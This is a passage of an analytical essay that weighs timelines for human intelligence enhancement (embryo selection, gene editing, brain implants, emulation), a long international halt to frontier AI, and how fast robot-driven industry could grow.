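Having more embryos to choose from increases the expected gain, but slowly. Going from ten embryos to a thousand raises i(n) only from 1.54 to 3.24. With 500 embryos and a score at the 33 percent ceiling, the expected gain is about 18 points, a little over 1 SD. Doctors can't safely extract that many eggs from a woman, so selection on this scale would require growing eggs in the laboratory, for example from skin cells.

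Laboratory-grown eggs and sperm would also make possible a more powerful method, iterated embryo selection. Technicians would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, cross these to make new embryos, and repeat the process for several generations in dishes before anyone became pregnant. *Choose the best of your virtual children* quotes Shulman and Bostrom's estimate that the new eggs and sperm would mature in six months or less. If each round added 6 points, the sibling-based ceiling, five rounds would add 30 points, or 2 SD, in about two and a half years. This calculation ignores the variation that each round uses up, and it assumes that a score stays accurate in embryos several generations removed from the people whose DNA went into it.

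Shulman and Bostrom also distinguished weak methods from strong ones. They expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years, according to the abstract in *New Paper* (2013), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Shulman had been a research fellow. They thought eggs and sperm derived from stem cells could enable very large changes.

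Editing an embryo's genes directly doesn't depend on the number of embryos, and Karavani and colleagues mention that children have already been born from edited embryos. But editing requires better knowledge than selection does. A polygenic score can use a variant that is only close to the one that affects intelligence, because the two are usually inherited together. Editing the nearby variant, however, achieves nothing. Each correct edit adds very little, so a large gain requires very many edits, and every cut risks damage elsewhere in the genome.

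*Embryo Selection For Intelligence* compares these methods in detail. Its time estimates are almost ten years old.

| Method | Possible gain | Main obstacle | Time estimate in 2016–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection among a few embryos | Under 1 SD | Few eggs, weak scores | Available |
| Selection among hundreds | 1 to 2 SD in practice | Growing eggs in the laboratory | More than 5 years |
| Iterated embryo selection | Many SD | Reliable control of the whole cycle from stem cell to embryo | More than 10 years, perhaps decades |
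| Embryo editing | No known limit | Unknown causal variants, few safe edits | A few edits possible at once |
| Writing a whole genome | The largest possible | Errors, and a cost of about $1 billion | More than 15 years |

The analysis also lists cloning, which would need no knowledge of genes. A clone of an exceptionally gifted donor might score 3 to 4 standard deviations above average. But cloning is illegal in many countries, and few parents would want a child related to only one of them or to neither. The analysis describes it as unlikely at any scale.

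Informed people still do not expect iterated selection much sooner than the earlier estimate of more than ten years, though that estimate sounds less distant now than it did then. In July 2026 kman, who wants germline engineering to happen, still expected it to take up to a couple of decades. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* warned that stem-cell research has no cost curve to extrapolate, and that a method can work in animals for years without anyone paying to bring it to patients.

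### Do the effects keep adding up?

In the comments on AI 2040, one participant thought that germline methods were very likely to produce a gain of 2 SD in the first generation, and pretty likely to produce 3 to 6 SD or more. A single round of selection among sibling embryos can't produce gains that large. Even with Shulman and Bostrom's accurate score, a gain of 2 SD (30 points) requires i(n) to reach 4, which takes nearly 20,000 embryos. The forecast therefore depends on the stronger methods, and on whether genetic effects still add up in combinations that no living person has.

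A toy model shows why some people are confident that human intelligence can be enhanced. Suppose 1,000 genes affect intelligence, each comes in two equally common versions, and one version helps slightly. Everyone carries two copies of each gene, so the average person has 1,000 helpful copies out of 2,000. The standard deviation is the square root of 2,000 × ½ × ½, or about 22 copies. People 3 SD above average in genetic endowment already exist, and they have only about 67 more helpful copies than the average person.

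The same model puts a person with all 2,000 helpful copies about 45 SD above average, which is not credible. Adding up the effects must stop working at some point, but data from ordinary people can't show whether that happens at 3 SD, 6 SD or much higher. The optimistic commenter raised the main worry, that genetic influences might have diminishing returns when combined with one another but still add normally to non-genetic influences. Researchers would then see effects that add up normally in the present population, but the first heavily selected children would fall short of predictions. The commenter thought this unlikely but not wholly implausible.

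There is also reason to doubt the scores themselves. *Science fictions* describes a 2022 analysis of British data that separated a variant's effect on the IQ of the person who carries it from its association, when carried by a parent, with the IQ of a child who does not inherit it. One would expect these to be positively correlated, but the analysis found a correlation of −0.59. The essay treats this as a sign of confounding that nobody yet understands, not as evidence that genes do opposite things in parents and children. Such an error would matter little to a couple choosing once among five embryos, but five rounds of iterated selection would compound it.

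A forecast gain of 2 standard deviations seems reasonable if iterated selection or extensive editing works at all, since people with that genetic potential already exist. A forecast of 6 standard deviations goes well beyond the evidence. Large gains would produce far more very high scorers than small ones. If average IQ rose by 6 points, about one child in 215 would score above 145, compared with one in 740 today. If it rose by 30 points, roughly one in six would.

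### Why editing adults is harder

Editing adults' genes would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Doctors would use a virus or a tiny fat particle to carry gene editors into the brain, where the editors would change many genetic variants in the person's cells. *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing*, a post by kman and GeneSmith, made this idea well known.

Delivering the edits to cells is the more familiar obstacle. An embryo starts as a single cell, and a change made there reaches the whole body. An adult brain has about 86 billion neurons behind a barrier that keeps most foreign particles out. According to the discussion of the post, one commercial delivery vehicle, Dyno bCap 1, carried genes into 5 to 20 percent of brain cells in animals. A scientist whose laboratory edits immune cells in dishes commented that even there it is very difficult to get above 70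 percent, and that the chemicals that help can't be used inside a body.

Development is probably the deeper obstacle. A commenter on AI 2040 listed changes between childhood and adulthood that are largely irreversible. Meshes of protein form around neurons and fix many of their connections in place, and the brain prunes long-range links and settles which nerve fibres to insulate. Many genetic variants that affect intelligence may do so by steering this process, in which case changing them in an adult would do little. Even a gene that remains active in adults may have had most of its effect on IQ during childhood.

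The two obstacles compound each other. Suppose a set of edits that would add 30 IQ points in an embryo reaches a fifth of an adult's brain cells, the top of the range for Dyno's vehicle. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that a fifth of the genetic effect can still be changed. If the benefit is proportional to both fractions, the gain is 30 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 1.2 points, even if every edit succeeds.

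Kman now calls the post "very overly optimistic" and doesn't think its method could work without big breakthroughs in both editing and delivery. In the same comment, kman still argued for a huge project to make those breakthroughs, since a small one could not get far, and described plans for a new organisation that would spend its first year mapping out possible methods of adult enhancement. Any date for the treatment is a guess while a leading advocate is still working out which methods to consider, but 2040 looks too early without much better AI help.

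Testing would be slow as well. An adult treatment might create a brain state that nobody has had before, whereas embryo selection stays close to combinations that nature already produces. Another objection in the thread was that improving something easy to measure, such as reaction time, may not improve philosophical insight. The commenters' most practical suggestion was a full catalogue of the causes of bad sleep, for doctors to use with tired patients.

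### Brain–computer interfaces

Brain-computer interfaces also work on adults, and unlike adult gene editing they have already helped some people. Neuralink's first patient, who is paralysed, received an implant in January 2024 and used it to move a computer cursor by thought. The implant had 1,024 electrodes, or about one for every 84 million neurons in the brain. Merge Labs, whose founders include Sam Altman of OpenAI, hopes to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of implanted wires.

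A brain implant that moves a cursor only has to read an intention the brain has already formed, but one that improved reasoning would have to supply something the brain lacks, in a form the brain can use. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubted that this was worth the surgery, because people can get most of the same benefits from a computer outside the body, using their eyes and fingers. Chatbots have strengthened that argument, since a person with an ordinary phone can now consult a system with more knowledge than any implant could hold.

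One reader who discussed AI 2040 with the AI Futures Project suggested ways an interface might go further, but considered all of them speculative and was not optimistic. Engineers could link several people's brains and give them a long time to learn to use the connection. They could add artificial long-range links within one brain, or attach lab-grown brain tissue to provide "more cortex". An implant might also handle calculations that neurons do badly, such as inverting matrices.

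A bolder proposal was to train an AI to imitate the signals of a mass of extra neurons, so that the brain would treat it as more of itself. Its supporter suspected that the algorithms would be compact, because neurons seem to learn from simple local rules. A critic replied that nobody can yet simulate real neurons closely enough for this to work. The supporter's estimate of 3 to 4 SD from interfaces therefore depends on solving a problem that also holds back brain emulation.

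The lead time for brain-computer interfaces is harder to estimate than for any genetic method. Surgery takes hours and a patient can learn to use a device within months, so the delay comes from the research. Nobody has yet shown even a small gain in general intelligence from which to extrapolate. Interfaces that raise intelligence could arrive before 2040 if someone finds the right idea, or interfaces could remain medical devices.

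### Whole brain emulation

An emulation would copy an existing mind but would not make a biological person more intelligent. Its owners could then run the copy faster than a living brain or make thousands of copies. To build an emulation, researchers must map the brain's wiring, work out how each part behaves, and simulate the whole on a computer.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring fields. Researchers already have complete wiring maps of the fruit fly and the zebrafish, according to Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation. A faithful copy of the whole brain is increasingly plausible for animals with fewer than a million neurons, according to the 2025 report, perhaps within the decade and for a few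 hundred million dollars at most.

Compared with a fruit fly, a mouse has about 500 times as many neurons and a human about a million times as many. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust study of the cost of mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to check the computer's tracing of each neuron would cost another $7–21 billion, at least 95 percent of the total. AI could take over this checking, and without paid proofreaders the cost would fall from $100–300 per neuron to about $4.

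The cost of mapping a neuron has already fallen a long way. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) traces it from about $16,000 in 1986 towards $1 by 2030. At $1 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost about $86 billion, which a large government could afford and which would be a very small sum in the economy of AI 2040. The microscopes might be a bigger problem. In the Wellcome estimate, imaging one mouse brain takes 20 electron microscopes five years. If the number of microscopes scales with the number of neurons, imaging a human brain in the same time would take almost 25,000, and probably more because human neurons are less densely packed.

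A map of a brain's wiring is not enough to emulate it. Nobody has recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain, and *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* describes a widening gap between researchers' ability to map wiring and their ability to record its activity. They may have to infer what a neuron does from its shape and chemistry. The commenter who doubted adult editing therefore thought wiring was not the bottleneck, and was unmoved by E11 Bio, a research group developing cheaper mapping methods, despite finding its work very cool. The commenter had also heard that an announcement by Eon Systems, a company working on emulation, was highly misleading.

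Researchers could close the gap by studying small animals, collecting data on wiring, chemistry and activity from the same brain to find out which details a copy needs. If they succeed with flies in the early 2030s, they would still have to emulate a mouse and then a human. A human emulation by 2040 would require every step to go well and a great deal of help from AI.

### The calendar, and what AI could do to it

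A child conceived in 2028 will be about eleven in 2040. If germline methods don't work until 2032, the first children they produce will be about seven. If the climb to superintelligence begins in 2040, enhanced researchers who are 25 at that point would have to have been conceived around 2014. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* reports that the first baby chosen with a polygenic score was born in mid-2020, so that child will turn twenty in 2040. But the scores of that time offered very little benefit, and only a handful of children were selected with them.

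Low uptake would limit the effect further. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, observes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't. According to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, probably no more than about a tenth of the American population would ever go through IVF for this purpose. If a tenth of children gained 6 points each, their generation's average would rise by 0.6 points.

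AI could speed up the laboratory work behind germline methods a good deal. It could search for the chemical signals that turn a skin cell into an egg, find causal variants in existing data, and design safer editors. It could do less to improve the accuracy of scores if their ceiling is 14 percent, because better software can't extract a signal that the common variants don't contain. It also can't do much to shorten pregnancy or childhood. If AI perfected iterated selection on the first day of 2030, five rounds of six months each would end in mid-2032, the first children would be born in 2033, and they would be seven in 2040.

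AI therefore makes the most difference to the adult routes, even though the evidence for them is weakest. One reader of AI 2040 complained that the discussion dwelt on present obstacles when the scenario assumes an AI that could remove them. That is a fair point about delivery, which looks like an engineering problem, but it is less convincing about development, because there may be no safe way to make an adult brain grow as a child's does.

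If an adult treatment is possible, its timing depends on how much AI speeds up experiments as well as thinking. Suppose, for illustration, that the treatment needs thirty years of research at today's pace and three years of trials, and that AI begins to help in 2032. If research becomes three times faster and the trials still take three years, the treatment arrives in 2045. If research becomes ten times faster, it arrives in 2038. Plan A's genius-level AIs, which work in the mid-2030s while superintelligence is still off limits, might provide the labour for a tenfold speed-up. A one-year takeoff would leave no such period for this research.

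Plan S allows time for germline methods, but they would take longer than its supporters sometimes suggest. If kman's estimate of a couple of decades is right and a strong method first works in 2046, the first children it produces will turn 25 in about 2072. If AI halves the research time, they will turn 25 in about 2062. Even then, a halt that began in 2030 would have to last more than thirty years before they could take over the work.

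## Would enhanced people make the transition safer?

People who want a halt that long usually want humanity to use it to produce people who can solve alignment, the problem of building an AI whose aims are good for people. They think the problem is too hard for anyone now alive. The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen worked on alignment for seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026), he concluded that he was not smart enough to solve it, and he doubts that anybody is. He now works on human enhancement.

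MIRI (2024) reported in its strategy update that two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also believe that people should not attempt alignment at their present level of ability, but should first enhance human minds and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. A comment on the update quotes Yudkowsky as saying that even 30 to 50 years of hard work would not be enough without enhancement, because our civilisation cannot tell real alignment work from bogus work. If he is right, a long pause without enhancement would achieve very little.

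Yudkowsky and Soares explain their reasons in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who often wrongly believed they had found a way to make gold. Scientists usually discover such mistakes by failing, but a failure with superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann would catch themselves rationalising, and would expect a plan to work only when it really would. They consider enhancement the most promising of several things to try during a shutdown, though they are very unsure it would succeed.

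### What Plan S would stop, and what might restart it

Versions of Plan S, the long halt to frontier AI, differ mainly in what would end the halt. Besides lie detectors and intelligence enhancement, Larsen's *Plan A* research list includes progress on alignment and human uploads (brain emulations). Alignment progress or lie detectors might come within years. Governments that waited for germline enhancement would probably have to wait until the 2060s or later.

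*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by MIRI staff, proposes a halt of this kind, enforced by a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would forbid anyone to train an AI with more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end AI chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. It would also ban research into better algorithms, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year, which over ten years would be a factor of about 59,000. A halt long enough for enhanced children to grow up would therefore depend much more on the research ban than on the chip limit.

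Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition could lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems and agreed on which methods work. They also want controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build the AI. This plan would require enhanced people only if Yudkowsky is right that ordinary researchers could never achieve such a record.

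A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of AI 2040 proposed a harsher version, which would destroy many of the existing chips and the factories and machines that make new ones. If the treaty then collapsed, it would still be 10 to 20 years before anyone could build advanced AI. The team thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but they worried about a covert project with 100,000 hidden chips. Such a project would gain little advantage in Plan A but might gain a great deal if few other chips existed. The commenter answered that most chips wear out after about five years, and that a hidden project would struggle to replace them.

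Any of these versions has to last a long time if its purpose is to allow time for enhancement. A treaty with a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year has a 21 percent chance of lasting thirty years. That rises to 55 percent if the yearly chance of collapse is 2 percent, and to 74 percent if it is 1 percent.

Benson-Tilsen thinks that work on enhancement is worthwhile even if AI will probably arrive first. In his *FAQ* on whether germline enhancement would come too late, he supposes that dangerous AI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, and that enhancement eventually makes the world safe. Moving that date from year 50 to year 40 then lowers the total risk by

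*0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.13 − 0.08 = 0.05*

or five percentage points. With a 10 percent chance each year, the gain is still about one point. But it shrinks quickly at higher rates, and at 20 percent a year it is only about a hundredth of a point. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled makes the higher rates harder to dismiss. Benson-Tilsen himself calls germline methods almost useless if AI of this kind arrives within 15 years, so the argument needs either slow progress or a halt that holds.

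### Would cleverer people race faster?

Plan S's writer, apparently Kokotajlo, doubted in replies to the AI Futures Project's readers that enhancement would make people more careful. The writer asked what would happen if gifted children raced to superintelligence and got there sooner because they were smarter. Many people at Anthropic and OpenAI already have very high IQs, so high intelligence and racing seem to go together today. The writer also imagined brain implants that drive people slightly insane. While scientists worked on a safer version, a million people might already be using the unsafe one and trying to build superintelligence in their basements.

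MIRI's history gives some support to both sides. Yudkowsky is very able, yet he and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. After looking into the problem, he decided that he had been completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003.

In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), on human intelligence amplification and existential risk, Benson-Tilsen argues that smarter researchers would more easily see that they were building something lethal. He concedes that clever people can talk themselves into convenient beliefs, but thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete. He also thinks AI developers would lose confidence if many obviously cleverer people told them to stop.

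The behaviour of today's AI leaders suggests that understanding the danger is not enough to stop them racing. Scher and colleagues cite Amodei, who estimates a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation, and Elon Musk, who has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. Each can believe that the race is dangerous and still think that dropping out alone would achieve nothing. More intelligent people would face the same problem, though they might be better at designing an agreement to solve it.

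Benson-Tilsen's better argument is that doing good takes more insight than doing harm. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. AI developers can also work by trial and error, whereas a method for aligning superintelligence may have to work the first time. Greater intelligence should therefore help alignment researchers more than AI developers.

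Even so, enhancement might not help in time. Suppose that, at the present speed, superintelligence is 20 years away and a reliable method of aligning it is 40 years away. If enhanced people double the speed of both, superintelligence arrives in 10 years and the method in 20. They would have to speed up alignment twice as much as AI development for the two to arrive together. If a treaty stops AI development, any speed-up in alignment helps. This is a good reason for Yudkowsky and Soares to insist on a shutdown first. They say enhanced researchers would need years or decades and could not win a race against companies that might finish in six years.

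### The reversal test

In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed asking people who reject an increase in intelligence whether a decrease would be better. Those who reject both are claiming that the present level happens to be about the best one, and they need to explain why. If they can't, they may simply be attached to the way things are. Benson-Tilsen applies this test to the risk from AI. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk and that today's level is unlikely to be the best possible, so raising intelligence would probably reduce the risk, though he says this is not really a proof.

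The commenter who argued for enhancement in the AI Futures Project thread wrote that if everyone were 3 standard deviations less intelligent, people would probably never notice the danger of superintelligence, even if they managed to build it. But only about one person in 740 would reach today's average, and such a world might never make an AI chip. Someone who cares only about AI risk can therefore consistently say that lower intelligence would be safer. It would be a terrible way to achieve safety, because that world would also be much worse at curing diseases and growing food.

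The test works better against people who think that more intelligence would make the world worse in general but would not welcome a poison that reduced it. Even then, it compares only two levels of intelligence, and Bostrom and Ord accepted that the costs and risks of moving between them could be a good reason to refuse. Kokotajlo's million unsafe implants are one such risk, and a decade in which only one of two rival countries has enhanced researchers is another. The test also can't show that enhancement deserves priority over other uses of a pause.

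### A few thousand researchers or a whole population

Yudkowsky and Soares have a team of researchers in mind, while the commenter wanted most of the population to benefit. The table compares the two, assuming that IQ follows a bell curve with an average of 100 across the world's 8.2 billion people. IQ tests are unreliable at very high scores, so the figures in the lower rows are rough.

| IQ above | People alive today | Among 5,000 people raised by 3 SD | If everyone rose by 3 SD |
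|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 11 million | 2,500 | 4.1 billion |
| 160 | 260,000 | 790 | 1.3 billion |
| 175 | 2,400 | 110 | 190 million |
| 190 | 8 | 7 | 11 million |

A group of 5,000 enhanced people would add about 790 to the 260,000 people who already have an IQ above 160. If alignment research needs people at that level, recruiting some of the existing ones would be faster and cheaper. Enhancing a small team makes sense mainly if the research needs people more intelligent than anyone alive. That would take gains of around 6 standard deviations, and the evidence is weakest for gains that large.

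Whether alignment is that hard is probably the main disagreement. The commenter suspected that it is and, borrowing an analogy from Benson-Tilsen, suggested that we might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. A commenter on the MIRI update, however, thought that ordinary people might solve the technical problem within ten years, perhaps much sooner. This commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists similarly spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they thought light travelled through, until Einstein did without it. The remedy would then be more researchers with different ideas, who could start now. The comment dates from early 2024, and nobody has settled the question since.

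If alignment is fairly easy, enhanced people would arrive after others had solved it. If it is very hard, enhanced researchers might be necessary, but governments would have trouble judging their results. Yudkowsky and Soares object to letting AIs solve alignment partly because people have no way of checking whether an AI's proposal is safe. People of ordinary ability might be no better at checking a proposal from a team far cleverer than themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that enhanced people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as the rest of us. They propose choosing visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly, and putting them in a well-designed institution, though they admit that worrying about a power grab is reasonable. Their reply is fairly convincing for modest genetic enhancement, but less so for brain emulation, which Soares has suggested as an alternative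 to building AI and Benson-Tilsen considers very dangerous.

Benson-Tilsen also has a reason to want many more than a few thousand enhanced people. Wisdom, sanity and persistence may be even harder to enhance than intelligence, so enhanced people who also have these traits would have to turn up by chance. If one person in a hundred has the right judgement, a team of 5,000 would contain about 50 such people, perhaps eight of them with an IQ above 160.

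A rise across the whole population would help governments and voters as well as researchers, but it would take much longer. Assuming a ban that stopped AI development for a century, Plan S put a 3 SD rise for everyone at least about 40 years away and called it very unlikely even in 60 years.

Such a rise could also make the halt harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to be able to watch for forbidden research partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for that research. If everyone's IQ rose by 3 SD, about 370 times as many people would have an IQ above 145, and inspectors might have to watch millions of capable researchers.

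Plan S suggests that a pause could also prepare the world in other ways, such as better public reasoning, open-source lie detectors, and rules that make developers prove their AI is safe. The commenter called most of these obviously weaker than enhancement, and doubted that public reasoning could improve much without widespread enhancement. They are weaker if safety depends on a scientific idea that nobody has been clever enough to have. But they could help the adults already in charge decades before enhancement could, and much of the danger comes from governments and companies that do not trust each other.

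### Who would get it, and who would object

Benson-Tilsen's support for enhancement depends partly on who can get it. Societies can usually restrain people who do dangerous things, because the majority disapproves and has the power to act. Wide access to enhancement would strengthen the majority too, but if only a few people can get it, a reckless minority could use it to evade the rules, or those who have it could become reckless. No technology starts out widely available, and the first users would probably be rich families or people chosen by a government. A team of enhanced alignment researchers would also be a small group with unusual abilities and great influence, so it would need outside supervision from the beginning.

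Governments may also compete over enhancement. *Augmentation Nation* (2025), from Harvard's Belfer Center, warns that China and Russia are speeding up work on human augmentation while American efforts lack a common strategy. The technologies it names include brain–computer interfaces, genetic changes that improve endurance, and wearable devices that work with the nervous system. Most of these are ways to make better soldiers, and a state that started a germline programme today would wait decades for its first researchers. Implants that made adults more intelligent would be more destabilising under a halt, because a treaty on chips would not cover them and either side could use its cleverer scientists to look for algorithms that need fewer chips.

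Laws would slow the uptake of enhancement in many countries. A 2020 survey of national policies by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies from gene-edited embryos, and none explicitly permitted them. In 2015 the United States Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of such pregnancies, and renewed the ban for years afterwards. The rules on choosing among unedited embryos vary more. American clinics can offer to score embryos for intelligence, while British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions on an approved list.

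Americans seem less hostile to embryo selection than these laws might suggest. In a survey that Michelle Meyer and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, 38 percent said they would be more likely than not to screen embryos to improve a child's chance of attending a top-100 college, and 28 percent said the same of gene editing. Real uptake would be lower, because answering a survey doesn't commit anyone to acting on it. Benson-Tilsen expects the legal obstacles to give way once the methods are safe, because parents who want to protect their children from disease would use almost the same technology.

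He may be right about disease prevention, but a government that presented enhancement as a way to control AI would need voters to accept both an unfamiliar use of genetics and a decades-long halt to AI, and many who favour one will dislike the other. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid tying the two together. They are willing to work with anyone who wants to shut down frontier AI, and to argue later about whether enhancement should be illegal or subsidised.

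## How fast could robots multiply, and what would they change?

Enhanced children take two decades to grow up, but a robot can start work the day it leaves the factory, and it can help build the next factory. Once robots can do every job in the supply chain, from mining ore to final assembly, their numbers can grow without any more people. Forecasters use the term "industrial explosion" for the accelerating growth in physical production that would follow.

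Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a network of factories in which machines make parts for other machines, which in turn make parts for others, so no single robot has to copy itself. Many of the machines would not look human. Robotic arms on factory floors and driverless excavators would do much of the work.

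### A simple model

Suppose that making one robot, together with its share of the factories, mines and power stations behind it, takes *c* robot-years of work, and that a fraction *d* of all robots wears out each year. If robots do nothing except make more robots, their number grows at the rate

*g = 1/c − d*

and doubles every ln 2 / g years, where ln 2 is about 0.69. The table takes d as 0.2, so that a robot lasts about five years.

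| Work to make one robot (c) | Growth rate (g) | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 robot-year | 0.8 | 0.9 years | 3,000-fold |
| 2 robot-years | 0.3 | 2.3 years | 20-fold |
| 4 robot-years | 0.05 | 14 years | 1.6-fold |
| 5 robot-years | 0 | Never | None |

Growth slows sharply as robots become harder to make, because a larger share of the work goes into replacing worn-out machines. Consumption also slows growth. If robots spend half their time building houses and cooking meals, their numbers grow as if each robot took two robot-years to make instead of one.

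Small differences in doubling time matter a lot over a slow takeoff. A million capable robots in 2030 would become about a billion by 2040 if their number doubled every year, but only 32 million if it doubled every two years. A robot that never stops works more than four times as many hours as a human worker, so a billion of them could do more work than the whole human workforce of roughly 3.7 billion. Thirty-two million could do the work of about 140 million people, somewhat fewer than now work in the United States. In a one-year takeoff, even the faster doubling rate would turn a million robots into only two million.

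### Where the estimates come from

Forethought expects three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, who might wear a camera and an earpiece and get instructions from a system that monitors the whole site. Forethought guesses that this could double the average worker's output, that better management could triple it, and that office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again. Together these make a twelvefold gain, which Forethought rounds down to tenfold. That looks generous, since ten times the output also takes far more machines and materials.

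In the second stage, robots replace the workers. Forethought estimates the robots' initial doubling time in two ways. American manufacturers produced about $2.60 of value in 2022 for every $5.40 of physical capital they owned, so they would need about two years to produce as much capital as they have. In the simple model, this makes c about 2.1 and the doubling time 2.5 years. Forethought thinks AI management could raise productivity two- to fourfold. A twofold gain would cut c to about 1 and the doubling time to 0.9 years.

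The other method starts from the price of a humanoid robot, which Forethought puts at about $100,000. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, with above-average skill, might do six times as much work and pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years because new factories are expensive, especially when built in a hurry. It then shortens the estimate to about a year because AI would replace the engineers whose salaries are part of the robot's price. The note's main text suggests a doubling time of about a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years".

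Growth would then speed up as manufacturers gained experience. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot stock. If it doubles after every three, and the first three doublings take a year each, nine doublings take 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 5.25 years instead of nine. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines assemble larger things. Small things copy themselves faster, as living organisms show. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought treats a doubling time of days or weeks as the limit. This stage is much more speculative than the others, because nobody has built such machines.

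Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the early estimate for embryo selection, made a similar argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He expected AI to guide human workers first and to convert existing industries, above all car making, to robot production. Car factories attract so much attention because of their scale. The world makes about 90 million vehicles a year, and at 1.5 tonnes each they weigh as much as nearly two billion 70-kilogram robots. But a robot has far more motors, gears and sensors per kilogram than a car, so weight is a poor guide to how hard robots are to make.

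AI 2027 relies on the same idea. In an earlier interview summarised by Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo compares converting car factories to the switch from civilian to military production in wartime. The United States made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 95,000 in 1944, or four doublings in four years, but output rose by only about a tenth in the last of those years. Wartime conversion is good evidence that existing factories can change products quickly, but weaker evidence that growth would continue once they had all been converted. Robots would have to build and staff new factories for growth to continue.

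The most detailed estimate comes from Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) and his longer series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses input-output tables, in which the American government records what each industry buys from every other. The tables show, for example, how much electricity, ore and machining it takes to produce a dollar's worth of aluminium. Other tables list each industry's buildings and equipment and how fast they wear out. Binder assumes that robots and computers replace every worker, that industries reinvest everything they produce, and that nobody invents anything new. He then calculates the fastest rate at which all 398 industries could grow together without any running short of inputs. With only one industry, his calculation would reduce to the simple model above.

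With free labour and present working hours, output doubles in 1.1 years. Adding the cost of computers and $30,000 for each robot lengthens this to 1.2 years, and making both ten times more expensive lengthens it to 2.1. Robots are a small part of the total because most of the effort goes into buildings, metals and machinery. Binder gets 1.2 years after also allowing for construction delays and more expensive mining, but with factories running around the clock. If people also consume a good part of the output, it doubles in about 2.2 years.

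Today's economy can't grow at that rate from the start because it produces the wrong mix of goods. Machinery is about 1 percent of American output and would be 17 percent in Binder's fastest-growing economy. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* traces the transition and uses energy supply as the best single measure of the economy's size. Power stations need a lot of capital, so energy supply grows slowly. If half of all output goes to investment and new plant takes six months to build, energy output doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. That leaves time for one or two more doublings within a decade of full automation, so energy output would grow perhaps eight- to sixteenfold in total.

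AI 2040 has much faster growth than Binder's economy. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote that says world output rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, which means it doubles every 1.3 years on average. The two are not directly comparable, because AI 2040 includes new technology and Binder's economy does not, and output measured in money may not track physical output. Even so, AI 2040 assumes either that the changeover goes quickly or that better technology makes up for a slow start.

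Better technology might shorten the doubling time. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets industries choose the best methods they have already used. Firms without human workers need no offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. They can also build cheap machines that wear out quickly, since making a machine last thirty years adds little value in an economy that doubles every year. Some old methods become attractive again, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which used many workers and relatively little machinery. That makes sense if robot labour costs almost nothing. With these changes, Binder's doubling time falls to between four and eight months, though he calls this part a "grab bag" of effects and is unsure of several.

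| Source | What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Robots, with present technology and abundant AI | About 1 year |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, part 1 | Output, all of it reinvested | 1.2 years |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, part 1 | Output, with people consuming some of it | 2.2 years |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, part 2 | Energy, starting from today's economy | About 4 years at first |
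| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, part 3 | Output, using the best existing methods | 4 to 8 months |
| AI Futures Project, AI 2040 | World output in the 2030s | About 1.3 years |

These estimates are less independent than they look in a table. Binder thanks Tom Davidson, who has also written on the industrial explosion, for comments, and Forethought thanks Binder for suggesting its first method. All the estimates also start from the point where AI can use a robot body as well as a person uses their own.

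### Where robotics stands in late 2026

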